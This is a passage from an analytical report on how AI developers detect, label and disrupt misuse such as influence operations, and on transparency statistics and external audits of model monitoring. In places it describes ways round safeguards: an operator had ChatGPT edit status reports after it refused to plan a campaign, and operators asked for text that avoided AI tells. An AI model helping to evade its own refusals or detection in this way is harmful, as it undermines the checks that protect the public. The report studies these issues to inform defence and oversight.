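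A label does not necessarily correct a false belief, because someone may know that AI made a picture and still accept the point it illustrates. For example, the images supporting the campaign against data centres might have persuaded people who were already angry about their electricity bills, with or without a label. A label can also lead people to doubt something true. The picture of Maduro with American forces was fake, but they really had captured him, and a viewer who saw the label "AI-generated" might have wrongly doubted the capture.

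The conclusions people draw from a missing label may matter just as much. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus-University in Weimar, warned in Indicator's second audit that incomplete labelling "may have unexpected consequences on online trust". People could place false confidence in unlabelled content, as Becker feared, but they could also distrust genuine pictures. The World Privacy Forum argues that the absence of C2PA metadata can make content seem less trustworthy, which would be unfair to anyone whose camera doesn't support it. C2PA says it does not want a two-tier system, but it has published the answer "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

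### Does C2PA mainly mark honest users?

When TikTok joined the C2PA steering committee in July 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that the platform had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. That total overstates the contribution of C2PA metadata, because it also includes content that TikTok identified through watermarks or that creators labelled themselves. The second Indicator audit is better evidence for C2PA. Four of the five platforms had improved in about five months, and LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI. They did so before the European and Californian marking laws took effect.

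David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, read the same audit differently, telling Indicator it confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Both readings are fair. Platforms were improving without a legal duty, but the companies had been promising labels since 2024, and the best of them still missed a third of the test content.

Other critics object that even complete adoption would catch the wrong people. The Next Web notes that OpenAI's marks do nothing about pictures from tools with less scrupulous makers, who have little reason to join. Someone planning a fraud can choose one of those tools or take a screenshot, while a shopkeeper who makes a poster with ChatGPT will probably leave the mark in place. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) adds that a label showing only that someone used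 AI groups legitimate users, including some disabled people and people writing in a second language, with people who mean harm. Masnick's point is about text, but it also applies to pictures.

Masnick also describes a scenario from WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to journalists anonymously. She has not used AI, but her editing software supports C2PA and prompted her for her name, email address and country when she installed it, so the metadata could identify her. This is a strong argument against putting personal details in a manifest by default, but a much weaker one against the marks that OpenAI adds, which don't include the user's identity.

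Critics are right that C2PA metadata will seldom stop someone who is determined to remove it. Their assumption that people who do harm will always remove it is less convincing, since Microsoft could still trace many of Storm-2139's images through their metadata.

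## What the published reports on influence operations show

OpenAI has published reports on influence operations since 2024, and Anthropic and Google now publish their own. These reports are the best record of what happens when a developer acts on misuse, because they describe the accounts it banned, the content it found and how far that content spread. They are much weaker evidence that the bans reduced harm, because nobody can count the views a banned operation would otherwise have received.

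### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates most of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company. Its six categories describe how far an operation's material has spread beyond the accounts that first posted it.

| Category | How far the material has spread | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform | False claims on X that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised |
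| 2 | It appears on several platforms without reaching real communities, or reaches several communities on one platform | "Stop News", after OpenAI corrected its rating |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food" and the Burke Institute |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry it | "No Bell", "Trolling Stone" and "Bogus Bylines" |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark" |
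| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None reported |

Investigators can often apply the scale using public evidence, and posting a lot does not by itself raise an operation's rating. But the categories rank the kind of spread, not the number of people reached. In February 2026 OpenAI put "Trolling Stone" at the low end of Category 4. This network defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and attacked the Argentinian edition of *Rolling Stone* for its reporting on him. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but a few Argentinian news sites ran its articles.

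OpenAI gave "Fish Food", its name for the accounts linked to Rybar, a lower rating than the campaign for Rudnev. It placed Fish Food at the top of Category 3 because it saw no mainstream outlet amplify the content. Rybar's main Telegram channel, which has about 1.4 million subscribers, almost certainly reached more people than the campaign for Rudnev did, so the ratings are a poor guide to which operation mattered more.

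### From Category 2 to Category 5

OpenAI's May 2024 report is now mainly of historical interest, since none of the five operations it describes scored above Category 2. Atlas News (2024) reports that IUVM, the Iranian operation, was rated Category 2. According to KQED, some posts by Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network, drew replies only from the network's other fake accounts. A Russian group used OpenAI's tools to debug a Telegram bot and to write the comments it posted.

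Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned at the time in an interview for GZERO Media's *Generative influence* that people should not "over-index" on the report. His caution proved right in October 2026, when OpenAI rated two operations at 4 and 5. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) noted that the company had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

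The higher scores don't show that AI made propaganda more persuasive. OpenAI may have become better at finding serious operations, and the ones it found in October relied heavily on older methods, such as false identities and articles placed in real publications.

| Operation | Who was behind it | Use of ChatGPT | Evidence that exposed it | Reach | Action by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fish Food", February 2026 | Accounts linked to Rybar | Posts, comments, translations and sales proposals | Generated text that matched posts on X and Telegram | Top of Category 3 | Banned the accounts |
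| "Cyber special operations", February 2026 | A user linked to Chinese law enforcement | Editing status reports, after ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign | The user's reports, which OpenAI compared with posts online | No rating; little engagement with most visible posts | Banned the account |
| Burke Institute, August 2026 | Operators very likely in Russia | Social media posts and logos | AI-generated posts that led to a website | Low Category 3 | Banned the accounts |
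| "Dark Clark", October 2026 | Operators in Russia | Mainly internal reports, with some forged documents and scripts | Internal reports, which OpenAI compared with news coverage | Category 5 | Banned the accounts and informed authorities |
| "Bogus Bylines", October 2026 | Operators apparently in Iran | Articles, pitches to editors, comments and internal reports | Articles under seven false names | Category 4 | Banned the accounts and informed authorities |

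OpenAI published its findings in every case, but the table's last column is otherwise short, because a developer can close only its own accounts.

Some of OpenAI's findings concerned plans. The main "Fish Food" user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including networks of social media accounts and paid articles in French-language media. The user also sketched campaigns in several African countries, the most ambitious with an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. One idea was to inflame street protests in Madagascar. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these proposals. OpenAI may have stopped a campaign before it began, or Rybar may never have found a customer.

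In the Burke Institute case, a few social media posts led OpenAI to a larger operation. Its models had written the posts to promote the institute, which presented itself as an expert community based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI then checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One article about migration appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food chemistry. OpenAI's models had written none of the articles on the site, so searching it for ChatGPT's output would have found nothing.

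### Dark Clark mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork

The "Dark Clark" operation is the strongest evidence that tracing outputs is not enough. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how people in Russia used an invented woman, Mia Clark, to control the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform that published work on relations between India and Latin America. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, explains that they used her name to hire and pay researchers in Latin America. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research, and believes the researchers did not know who employed them.

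The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. In Peru they posed as education officials and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Moscow uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. According to the operators' own reports, some schools did so and sent back photographs. The operators said they then placed stories about the events in Peruvian and Polish media, accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism. OpenAI confirmed that the articles appeared, and one drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

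Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to make campaign content. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes exceptions in which the operators had ChatGPT forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of this material later appeared online. Fact-checkers and officials rebutted at least some of the operation's false claims.

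A text watermark would not have helped with the internal reports, because nobody published them, or with the research articles, because people seem to have written most of them. It might have helped with a forged document if the operators had posted the marked text largely unchanged. A developer that waited for journalists to send it suspicious content would probably have found a few forgeries but missed the organisation that made them.

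OpenAI learned much more because the operators typed updates on the campaign for their bosses into ChatGPT. In *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, Huo (2026) notes that these updates revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The finding depended on access to conversations, which privacy groups want developers to limit. It supports letting investigators examine suspicious accounts but does not show that a developer needs to keep everyone's chats for years.

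A developer also has to decide which paperwork is suspicious. OpenAI wrote in its October 2025 report that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text or build a website could be innocent or part of an abusive operation. A request to edit a progress report is just as ordinary. The details exposed the operators in this case, but a filter that flagged every internal report would mostly flag office workers.

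OpenAI found that some of the reports exaggerated the operators' successes or credited them with events they had nothing to do with. This casts more doubt on the evidence about the schools in Peru, which comes partly from those reports, than on the evidence about the published articles, which OpenAI checked.

It is also unclear who was responsible. The operators claimed credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Others had already linked that story to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations. The operators also asked ChatGPT about Politology repeatedly. They might have belonged to it or wanted credit for its work, and OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both the ChatGPT activity and the story.

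### Articles under false names

The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used ChatGPT more directly. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to help write pitches to editors. OpenAI found that about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, had published or republished nearly 100 articles under the seven names. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

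The contrast between the articles and the comments fits Nimmo's argument about distribution. The same operators used the same model for both, but the articles did better because editors gave the fake journalists access to a newspaper's existing readership, whereas fake accounts have to build their own.

"No Bell", a likely Russian operation that OpenAI reported in February, followed the same pattern in Africa. Its most-followed Facebook page had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it. But several African news sites published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name but no credible evidence that he existed. His photograph matched one on the profile of a St Petersburg law student.

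The operators knew that AI text might give them away, so they asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes to avoid em dashes. In one article on a Ghanaian website, someone had deleted the dashes and left a garbled sentence. A search of the university's records would have given an editor reason to doubt Godsin, even without an AI detector. News outlets can therefore help prevent this kind of misuse in a way that developers and social media platforms cannot.

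"Bogus Bylines" also tests the claim that developers can catch operations while they are being built. The earliest article OpenAI found appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, the month of its report. The operators may not have used ChatGPT throughout, but they had about 15 months to place articles before OpenAI exposed them. The report does not name the publications, which makes it harder for their readers to learn that they were misled.

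### What Anthropic and Google add

Anthropic says the users it acted against between December 2025 and August 2026 included state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. The influence cases in its September 2026 report include the fake-news operation in Bangladesh and the Kenyan account it found with the help of a tip from OpenAI. Both involved repeat offenders, which supports the view that a single ban seldom ends a case.

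Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse that Anthropic describes involved its most powerful Fable or Mythos models. The propagandists evidently managed with less capable ones. This makes bans less effective, because a propagandist who loses access to Claude needs only another model that can write and translate competently, and many companies offer one.

Google's experience looks similar. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 described people in China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia using Gemini to produce political satire and propaganda. Google said that it had not found the generated content in circulation and that none of the attempts had produced a breakthrough for influence campaigns. The users may never have published the content, or Google may not have recognised it after they edited it.

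In the hacking section of its report, Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it, by considering the attack's speed, scale and depth. Reports on influence operations would benefit from the same comparison. The Breakout Scale rates the combined effect of all an operation's methods, so "Dark Clark" scores a 5 whether ChatGPT was essential or only saved the operators some time writing. OpenAI judged that both October operations resembled complex campaigns from before the AI era, with AI making "some of the workflows easier".

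### Operators who use several models

Many operators use models from more than one developer. The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Gemini and asked it to modify an image that Gemini had apparently made. The edited image became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. An investigator who checked that banner might find signs of either company's model or both, and neither company would have seen all the work.

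"Stop News", another Russian operation, divided the work more systematically. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the operators had ChatGPT write a video script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces and write a video-model prompt for each piece. They then had ChatGPT translate the whole script into French. OpenAI could not confirm which company's model produced the videos. Any watermark added by the video model would have led an investigator to that company and not to OpenAI, which held the script.

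OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes found the same people misusing their models. In October 2025 OpenAI linked an operation it called "A2Z" to the actor in a case that Anthropic had published, and cited this as an example of an operator moving between models. Anthropic's case concerned a business that sold influence campaigns and used Claude to write comments and to decide when its fake accounts should like, share or reply to other people's posts. Outsiders could not trace a like to Claude because it contains no text.

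Lautman cites an investigation by the research group INPACT, which found invoices showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. The invoices were tied to a man who coordinated Politology's activities in the Central African Republic, but INPACT did not establish whether his accounts were connected to "Dark Clark". If one developer bans an organisation like this, the organisation may just move its work to a subscription it already has with another.

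Warnings between companies can help with that, as the Kenyan case suggests, but not when the operators run a model themselves. The Chinese user who described "cyber special operations" reported that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two models that anyone can download. OpenAI could not verify this, but if true, no ban could stop that work.

### What happened after bans and exposure

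"Stop News" is the best-documented case of an operation that came back. OpenAI first reported on it in October 2024. A year later it had banned more accounts that were producing material for websites posing as the same African and British news outlets. The operators had used ChatGPT to make an unusually large number of images, but now made few. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, also found that after OpenAI and Meta published their reports, "the use of AI-generated images has fallen drastically".

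This is some of the clearest evidence that a developer's action changed what an operation did, although it does not show that the operation did less harm. The operators turned to short videos with an AI newsreader, apparently made with other companies' tools. Their most-viewed TikTok video had 63,300 views and their least-viewed had 87. Their main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025.

OpenAI also lowered the operation's rating from Category 3 to Category 2. The change corrected a mistake, so it is not evidence that the first bans worked. OpenAI had based the higher rating largely on partnerships with British websites, but VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that these partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited flaws in the websites to add their own content.

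Spamouflage has also continued despite repeated exposure. Meta linked it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement in August 2023. In May 2024 OpenAI exposed one of its websites, which published personal information about dissidents. The Chinese user OpenAI described in February 2026 was still citing that website as an example of the teams' work. OpenAI also found an X account that had attacked both Japan's prime minister and long-standing targets of the Chinese police.

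A refusal may achieve little. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, which may have delayed the operators but did not stop them. About two weeks later, the user had a status report that broadly followed the original plan and dropped only the section on Inner Mongolia.

The campaign still reached almost nobody. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI checked had more than four views, and the most popular meme it found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The user said that social media platforms removed nearly 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. OpenAI's models do not appear to have produced any of the posts, so the platforms' removals and the dull material probably explain the low figures better than anything OpenAI did.

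Exposing an operation publicly can alert the people it has used, which a ban alone does not do. After OpenAI's report on the Burke Institute, the institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank. But when Fortune (2026) contacted a woman listed as an author on the institute's site, she had not known that it was using her name. The Council on Foreign Relations found at least three of its current and former experts on the site, none of whom had heard of the institute. These people could now object publicly, and the researchers whom "Dark Clark" had hired could learn who they had been working for. These benefits remain even if the operators start again under another name.

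### Harm that view counts miss

The Chinese "cyber special operations" also show why reach can be the wrong measure. The user claimed that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. That would be a poor result for an advertising campaign, but the operators were often trying to wear down one person, which does not require a large audience.

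The operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian. OpenAI found an X account called the "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted an obituary at about the right time. The operators also said they had provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, and searches for his name brought up impostors. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints caused the restriction.

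Some of the user's reports described targets who lost followers, posted less or gave up altogether. If those claims are true, some of the most harmful work in OpenAI's 2026 reports came from an operation with no Breakout rating. Platforms that accept reports from outsiders also risk being deceived. In one case, operators apparently gave a platform forged US county court documents to try to get content removed. A platform that receives a lead from an AI developer therefore needs to be sure that the developer really sent it.

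### What independent studies measured

In *Generative propaganda* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began to use generative AI. The site produced more disinformation afterwards and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, its later articles were as persuasive as its earlier ones.

This is better evidence about what AI contributes than most developers' reports offer, because it compares the same site with and without AI. But it covers only one site, other things may have changed at the same time, and it does not show how many people the extra articles persuaded in real life. The results suggest that the site would have published less if a ban had forced it back to its old methods, though a ban might have made no difference if the site had moved to another model.

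For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade people moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 points.

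The result is reassuring about one kind of hidden influence, but most of the operations in OpenAI's reports placed articles, flooded comment sections or harassed dissidents. They did not control the assistant that their targets used every day. The experiment also tested views on a policy, whereas "Dark Clark" spread false stories about events. People might believe a forged document even if they would not change their minds about a tax.

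Neither study tested whether bans work. Together, they suggest that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce more reliably than it makes hidden persuasion effective. A developer that raises an operation's costs may therefore do more good than the operation's view counts suggest, but only if the operators cannot easily find another model.

### Why low reach does not prove that disruption worked

Developers often report that an operation had little reach when they found it. This doesn't show that they stopped it in time, because most influence operations may fail anyway. For example, if 95% of operations would never find an audience, and a developer banned 20 typical ones, about 19 would fail even if the bans had no effect.

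The published cases are not typical. Investigators are probably more likely to catch careless operators, which would make operations as a whole look less successful than they are. Developers choose which cases to publish and may prefer striking ones, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody outside the companies can tell how far these biases cancel out.

High reach does not prove that disruption failed, because an operation might have spread further without it. "Dark Clark", for example, had already reached Category 5 by the time OpenAI reported on it. The Burke Institute had small audiences on most platforms, and a dozen associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI thought the operation mattered because of what its operators had built and could expand later. If so, the ban may have prevented harm that had not yet begun, which no measurement of reach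 in August could have shown.

Developers could get better evidence by recording how often an operation posted, and how many people saw the posts, for several months before and after a ban. The Burke Institute would suit this test because its operators used ChatGPT for the promotional posts but not for the articles on the website. If the posts became rarer or clumsier while the website stayed the same, the ban would be a likely explanation. If neither changed, the operators would probably have found another model.

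## Whether outsiders can check what developers report

A developer could run that comparison on its own records, but readers would have to take the result on trust unless someone else could see the figures. Much of what developers publish about misuse has this problem. A threat-intelligence report covers cases the company picked, so it can't show how common an abuse is. The counts in a transparency report can't show whether any particular ban was right.

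### What the counts include

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, and the total has since fallen and risen again.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
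| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

The totals don't show why bans more than doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have faced more abuse, caught more of it, had more users or counted more kinds of ban. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans for breaking its usage policy. Five months later, Anthropic (2026) also listed breaches of its commercial terms and of its rules on where people may use Claude. The same total could therefore include a student who did homework from an unsupported country and someone who wrote ransomware.

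Child-safety figures are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. In the first period, it described matching uploads against known abuse images. By the second, it was also using classifiers, which can find images that nobody has catalogued. Some of the eightfold increase probably came from this added detection.

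OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a digest of an Ars Technica story, gives 947 reports covering 3,252 pieces for the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces for the first half of 2025. Reports rose about 79-fold in that year but pieces of content only 23-fold, because the average number of pieces per report fell from about 3.4 to about one.

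OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or piece of content, so the total is not a count of offenders. The reported content also includes images that people uploaded and requests for abuse material. The figures therefore don't show how much abuse material OpenAI's models produced, which is what matters most for a developer's duties regarding its outputs.

OpenAI lists no totals for bans or appeals on its main transparency page, but the page links to the company's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which cover moderation and complaints. OpenAI also publishes counts of government requests for data on that page, and Anthropic publishes its own counts in separate reports.

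Google, Meta and Microsoft have long published counts of government data requests, but they also run email, social networks or cloud storage, so company-wide totals reveal little about their AI models. According to Briefly, Google publishes statistics on its reports to NCMEC without specifying what share involve AI. Meta's counts of posts removed from Facebook don't show how many people misused its AI assistant. Microsoft documented Storm-2139 in unusual detail, but one case can't show how often it suspends customers of its AI services. xAI disclosed its numbers of suspensions and NCMEC reports for 2026 in a lawsuit against a user, where large numbers helped its case. Regular reports would be more useful because readers could see when the numbers changed and ask why.

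### The 832 accounts

Anthropic has also published a study that falls between a case report and a count. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Anthropic banned other accounts for the same reason that year, but the study included only those with enough detail to map onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' techniques.

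For each account, the researchers summarised what the user had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to the database. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They then scored each user from 0 to 100, combining the threat the user seemed to pose, how much Claude contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

The researchers add these parts, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them. If the parts were 0, 30 and 25, multiplying them would give 0, while adding them would give 55. Guru and colleagues are concerned with cases such as an inexperienced user who, while experimenting with a coding tool, accidentally makes an exploit that can spread by itself. The exploit is dangerous even though the user means no harm, and a score of zero would hide that danger. The drawback is that the score measures how concerning a case looks and doesn't predict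 whether an attack would succeed.

The share of the users who scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The score draws partly on Anthropic's classifiers, so an improved classifier could change both which accounts had enough detail to include and how high they scored.

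Selection alone could produce a rise like this. Suppose Anthropic banned 1,000 accounts for cyber misuse in each half of the year, and 200 were higher-risk each time. In the first half, it had enough detail to study 100 of the higher-risk accounts and 200 of the others, so a third of the studied accounts were higher-risk. In the second half, investigators concentrated on serious cases and had enough detail to study 140 higher-risk accounts and 110 others. The higher-risk share in the study rose to 56%, although the true share was 20% in both halves.

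These numbers are invented, and the real increase may well reflect a change in what attackers do. The researchers point out that users increasingly asked for help with work inside a network they had already entered. Account discovery, finding valid accounts inside such a network, rose by 8.9%, while phishing, a common way to get in, fell by 8.6%. But the researchers' figures come from the same selected accounts, so they can't show whether attackers in general changed what they do.

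Readers also can't calculate a rate of misuse from the study. Anthropic banned about 2.14 million accounts for all reasons in 2025, or roughly 2,600 for every account in the study, but the study doesn't give the number banned for cyber misuse. Guru and colleagues list growth in the number of people using AI for cyber operations as a finding. That number may be growing, but a larger share of higher-risk cases in a selected group of accounts isn't evidence that it is. Anthropic could help by publishing how many accounts it banned for cyber misuse in each half of the year, and how many of those had enough detail to include in the study.

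The study is much better evidence about how serious attackers differ from one another. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary, reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques is a poor way to spot the dangerous ones. One espionage group scored the maximum of 100 with only 30 techniques, because it had built software that let Claude carry out much of the attack by itself. Defenders can use that finding without knowing how common such groups are.

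The researchers also checked whether the ranking depended too heavily on their judgement of each user's technical skill. Removing that component left the top six in the same order and barely changed the rest. Outsiders can explore the techniques in an interactive tool, but Anthropic anonymised the data, so they can't rescore the accounts themselves.

### When the developer is also the target

OpenAI had a stake in the subject of its June 2026 report. It banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China. One produced posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The other, which OpenAI linked to fake X accounts claiming that hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data, criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI depends on data centres and on its customers' trust, so it benefits if people associate complaints about electricity bills and stolen user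 data with foreign propaganda.

The evidence on the data-centre posts is fairly strong. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese but asked for comments in which they posed as Americans. They also requested comic strips about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available at times of high demand. OpenAI found the comments and images on X, posted by accounts that looked inauthentic. The users also uploaded a report on how to build accounts that evade platforms' detection systems, which is hard to explain innocently.

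OpenAI had less evidence about the accounts that attacked it directly. None of them appeared to have posted text from its models, so it relied on their behaviour on X. Some reposted a ChatGPT-written post from the tariff campaign, about American intelligence agencies allegedly hacking mobile networks. Another time, accounts from both groups quoted the same tweet by an unrelated user within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them all without input from OpenAI.

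This suggests that the accounts were fake and that the two groups were connected. It is weaker evidence that the same people ran both groups, since a business that sells fake engagement could have served two clients. OpenAI accordingly called the accounts only "likely" part of the same network and named no institution behind the tariff campaign. It also found that one account had posted the same images as an earlier Chinese operation, but did not treat this as proof of a connection.

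OpenAI also rated the activity as Category 1, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, and reported that most of the posts drew little or no engagement. A company that wanted to exaggerate the threat would probably have chosen a higher rating, so OpenAI's reporting looks careful on these points.

OpenAI's interest shows more in what it chose to emphasise. It devoted a separate report to operations that had reached almost nobody, arguing that they mattered because they revealed what Chinese operators were testing. In support, it cited a 2022 campaign, documented by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant, against companies trying to reduce dependence on Chinese rare earths. The comparison supplies a plausible motive but doesn't help identify who ran the accounts. The same ChatGPT users also tried to harass Chinese dissidents, and one cluster produced antisemitic comments.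 OpenAI put the debate about AI in the report's title but gave no counts of accounts or posts, so readers can't judge how much of the users' work concerned that debate.

The complaints can also be valid even though fake accounts repeated them. Many of the data-centre posts appeared alongside links to genuine news stories, and OpenAI called the debate legitimate when it announced the report. People can sincerely worry about their electricity bills even though someone in China pretended to share that worry. OpenAI also described the claims of a data breach as "entirely false". That may be right, but fake accounts can repeat true claims, and nobody could check OpenAI's denial from the evidence in the report.

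### What would let someone else confirm a case

Technical indicators, such as web domains or traces of malicious software, are easier for outsiders to check than some other parts of a case report, because other companies can search their own systems for the same people. Anthropic published a list of indicators in the dating-app case. For the activity in its cyber study, it shares indicators and findings with partners in government and industry. Those partners can use them to protect themselves, but everyone else has only the summary.

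Published posts and websites are the easiest evidence for journalists and academics to use. In the "Stop News" case, VIGINUM and other researchers used them to show that OpenAI's rating was too high. But this evidence disappears quickly. Once X has suspended an account, a reader of OpenAI's June report has only screenshots, which don't show who else shared a post or what the account did the next day. A developer could save the posts with an independent archive before alerting the platform.

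X could check its records to see whether the accounts in the June report shared devices or logins. A match would be better evidence of a single operator than two reposts. X's suspensions are already some independent evidence that the accounts were fake, but not that they were Chinese.

Only someone with access to OpenAI's records could confirm that ChatGPT wrote the comments. The comments are too short for a text watermark to help much. OpenAI's public checker might recognise the cartoons if the signals in them survived the upload to X, but anyone using it would still be relying on OpenAI's own tool. A researcher who could read the prompts under a confidentiality agreement could check OpenAI's claims much better, and could also judge whether the published examples were typical.

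Companies have good reasons, discussed earlier, to withhold their detection methods and some names. Some figures are available only in vague form. Anthropic, for example, reports American national-security requests annually, after a one-year delay, and gave the 2024 number as between 0 and 99. But none of these reasons justifies withholding the number of accounts a company banned for fraud, for influence operations and for hacking, because a fraudster would learn almost nothing from the totals.

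### Common formats and outside review

The Digital Services Act already requires a common format for some of this information. Under the Act, OpenAI must report what it did in response to government orders, users' notices and complaints, and how it used automated tools and human moderators. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accompanies standard templates that contain the company's figures. But the rules cover only certain features of a chatbot. Part of Anthropic's report is about web addresses that the company and its search provider block, which has little to do with someone who uses an API to write propaganda.

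With a shared vocabulary, developers could describe the same behaviour in the same terms in their case reports. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to extend ATT&CK, which has no label for an AI agent that chains the steps of an attack together by itself. Agreeing on what a company must count will probably be harder. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, pointed out that four years after the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, it still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. The institute also noted that a proposed framework for advanced AI would leave key measurements for a government body to develop later with the companies being measured.

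Independent bodies that settle disputes between users and social media platforms are an example of outside review. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, over half of them eligible. Where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It overturned 52% of decisions to remove content.

People mainly dispute decisions they think are mistaken, so these figures don't mean that platforms get most decisions wrong. But the same is true of appeals to Anthropic, and only about 3% succeed. Banning an account differs from removing a post, but the gap is large enough to strengthen the case for having an outsider recheck a sample of Anthropic's bans.

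### What the White House accord's auditors would check

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI promised outside checks on how they monitor their models when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an external auditor or evaluator to check the same thing, and has an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

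The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 but have set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January 2027 to review compliance.

The auditors will probably not examine misuse reports. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) closely summarises the accord, under which auditors are to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection" work as intended. The accord describes these controls in terms of what models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An auditor could reasonably read this to include the classifier that blocked the chikungunya application. Only a much broader reading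 would include influence operations, romance scams or the accuracy of a published attribution, none of which the summary mentions. The auditors report to the board committee, and the summary mentions no duty to publish their findings.

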